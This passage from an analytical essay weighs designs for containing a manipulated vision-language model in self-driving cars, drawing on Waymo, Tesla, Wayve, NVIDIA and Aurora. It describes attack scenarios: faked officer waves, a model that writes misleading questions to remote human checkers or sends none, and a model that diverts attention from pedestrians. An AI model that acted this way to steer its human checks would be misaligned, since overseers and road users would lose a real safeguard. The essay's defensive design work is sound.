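In the example of the officer at the red light, a speed limit lets the car stop for a pedestrian it detects and makes any collision it causes less severe, but it also keeps the car in the intersection longer. A cap of 10 miles per hour lengthens the earlier 4.5-second crossing to 5.6 seconds. During the crossing, a truck on the cross street moving at 14 meters per second travels 78 meters instead of 63, so the car's sensors have to see farther to be sure that the way is clear.

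A time limit restricts how long a false message can affect the car. If an officer's wave permits one crossing and the permission lapses after ten seconds, an attacker who fakes the message can get the car through one red light, but not through red lights for the whole drive. One crossing is enough to cause a crash, so the limit works better alongside other protections than in place of them.

### Asking a second source

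Waymo treats its detailed map as one more input, a kind of memory that frees the computer to deal with whatever is new, such as a sudden detour or a temporary stop sign. Fires and officers are also new, so the map can't confirm that either is there. It can confirm that the proposed response is reasonable, for instance that a side street leads back to the route or that a U-turn is legal. That is nearly enough for a fire, because a false report then causes only a short detour on legal roads. It doesn't help with an officer, since the map would only confirm that the intersection has a traffic light.

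Other sensors can limit the damage from a false wave. If the car may enter the intersection only when lidar and radar show that cross traffic has stopped, the VLM alone can't send it into a truck those sensors detect, but it could still make the car run a red light.

Remote staff are the only source that can judge whether the officer is real and what the gesture means, and they could also recognize a burning car. Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and that a car can use or reject the advice. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to centers in the United States and 250 to those abroad.

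Those figures describe only the connection. A person also has to become available, look at the scene and decide. According to WIRED, Austin officials said that reaching a remote agent had taken up to three minutes in the past. As of February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If 1,000 cars requested help at once and each request took an agent 30 seconds, the last car would wait about seven minutes. If an outage also brought down wireless service, the cars couldn't receive any help, as a commentary from Stanford CIS notes.

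So a car that relies on people still needs a fallback for when nobody responds. In that case, Aurora's driverless trucks perform a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). That works for a truck with a shoulder to pull onto, but it works less well for a robotaxi when an officer wants the intersection cleared.

How the car combines its sources also matters, as the school bus case shows. Waymo's car went ahead on the agent's answer. A stricter rule would keep the car stopped until both the agent and the car's own software found the bus's signals inactive. If each wrongly gives permission 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both do so only 0.04% of the time. But the car would also wait more often. If each wrongly withholds permission 5% of the time, the car waits needlessly in almost 10% of cases,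 which could delay an ambulance behind it.

A human's check on the VLM can easily lose its independence. If the VLM triggers the call for help, writes the question and selects the image, a manipulated model can send the wrong question or none at all. A person who answers "is the officer waving us through?" from a single frame may repeat the model's mistake. The answer would be a more independent check if the person received live video and another component triggered the call.

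### Messages that direct attention

A VLM's message could name a place in the image and something to look for there, such as "possible smoke, 60 meters ahead", without mentioning motion. Another component would then examine that area more closely, and the car would change its motion only if that component found evidence of its own.

This may be the best of the four arrangements for the burning vehicle. The smoke detector with the 5% false-alarm rate becomes practical because it runs only where the VLM has pointed, and if the VLM points to the wrong place, the detector usually raises no alarm. Waymo describes a stronger role for its VLM, whose signal can change the car's route.

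Attention to the officer helps only if the car has a second component that can read gestures. According to WIRED, an Austin police lieutenant told regulators that Waymos often fail to recognize or respond to officers' hand signals, so a developer shouldn't assume such a component exists and works. Without it, the message can at most summon a remote agent.

Directing attention gives the model some authority. If a closer look at one part of the scene takes computing time away from the rest, a manipulated model could point at an empty sidewalk while a child steps off the opposite curb. Engineers can prevent this by running ordinary detection everywhere at its usual rate and adding the closer look on top of it. They also have to limit how many calls for human help the model can trigger, or it could create a backlog like the one in San Francisco.

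### What the developers argue

Companies disagree about how far to divide the work between components, mostly for reasons that have little to do with attackers. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes the dispute. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said that a single large model like the company's own EMMA makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. His reasons are speed, accuracy and validation. When an object appears from behind a parked car, milliseconds matter. If engineers know what objects are in a scene, they can test whether the sensor-fusion component finds them without judging the whole system at once. Waymo also has an independent trajectory check, which is meant to catch the driving model's remaining errors.

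This argument works well for ordinary errors, and Waymo's driving record supports it. The company reports a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, over more than 100 million driverless miles. That is strong evidence about the whole system in the conditions it encountered. But it doesn't separate the VLM's contribution from that of the lidar or the check, and it leaves out failures that aren't crashes, such as blocking an ambulance. Miles driven without an attack also can't show how the car would respond to one. Because the components are separate, testers could insert a false VLM message and measure the effect, but Waymo reports no such test in the two posts describing its approach.

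The parts of Waymo's system are not fully separate, because its engineers train them together. Errors in the final decision adjust both the VLM and the sensor-fusion encoder. As with any learned planner, training determines how much the decoder relies on the VLM, but the VLM's mistakes during training may look nothing like those an attack would cause.

Tesla once used a modular system because it was easier to debug. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, said the company gave that up because "codifying human values was really difficult". The officer illustrates the difficulty, since nobody can write a rule for every gesture in every situation. Tesla and Wayve both stress the simplicity of one large learned model, and expect simple designs trained at larger scale to win in the end, as they have in other areas of AI. Wayve also says its model adapts more easily to new cities and conditions.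 These arguments concern how well the car drives when nobody is interfering with it. An attacker can't corrupt messages between components in a single model, because there are none, but if a sign fools the model, no other part of the driving model can catch the error.

Wayve's design may not rely entirely on a single model. The company's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and in 2024 Wayve described training an "Emergency Reflex" in simulation, which could draw on other kinds of sensors. Understanding AI found no details of how the subsystem works. It limits the main model's authority if it has its own sensors and can override that model. If it only adds information to the model's internal features, the main model can still outweigh it.

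NVIDIA addresses this by running a learned stack and a classical one side by side. The case for this is persuasive for faults that affect only one of them. It doesn't resolve the example of the officer at the red light, because a classical stack with a strict red-light rule will keep the car stopped, and the car still has to follow either that stack or the model. NVIDIA supports its approach with safety certification, monitors for corrupted data, and road and simulator results for Alpamayo, all of which concern faults and ordinary driving. The evidence on manipulation comes from a study in which researchers garbled Alpamayo's text input, but they tested the model without a classical stack beside it.
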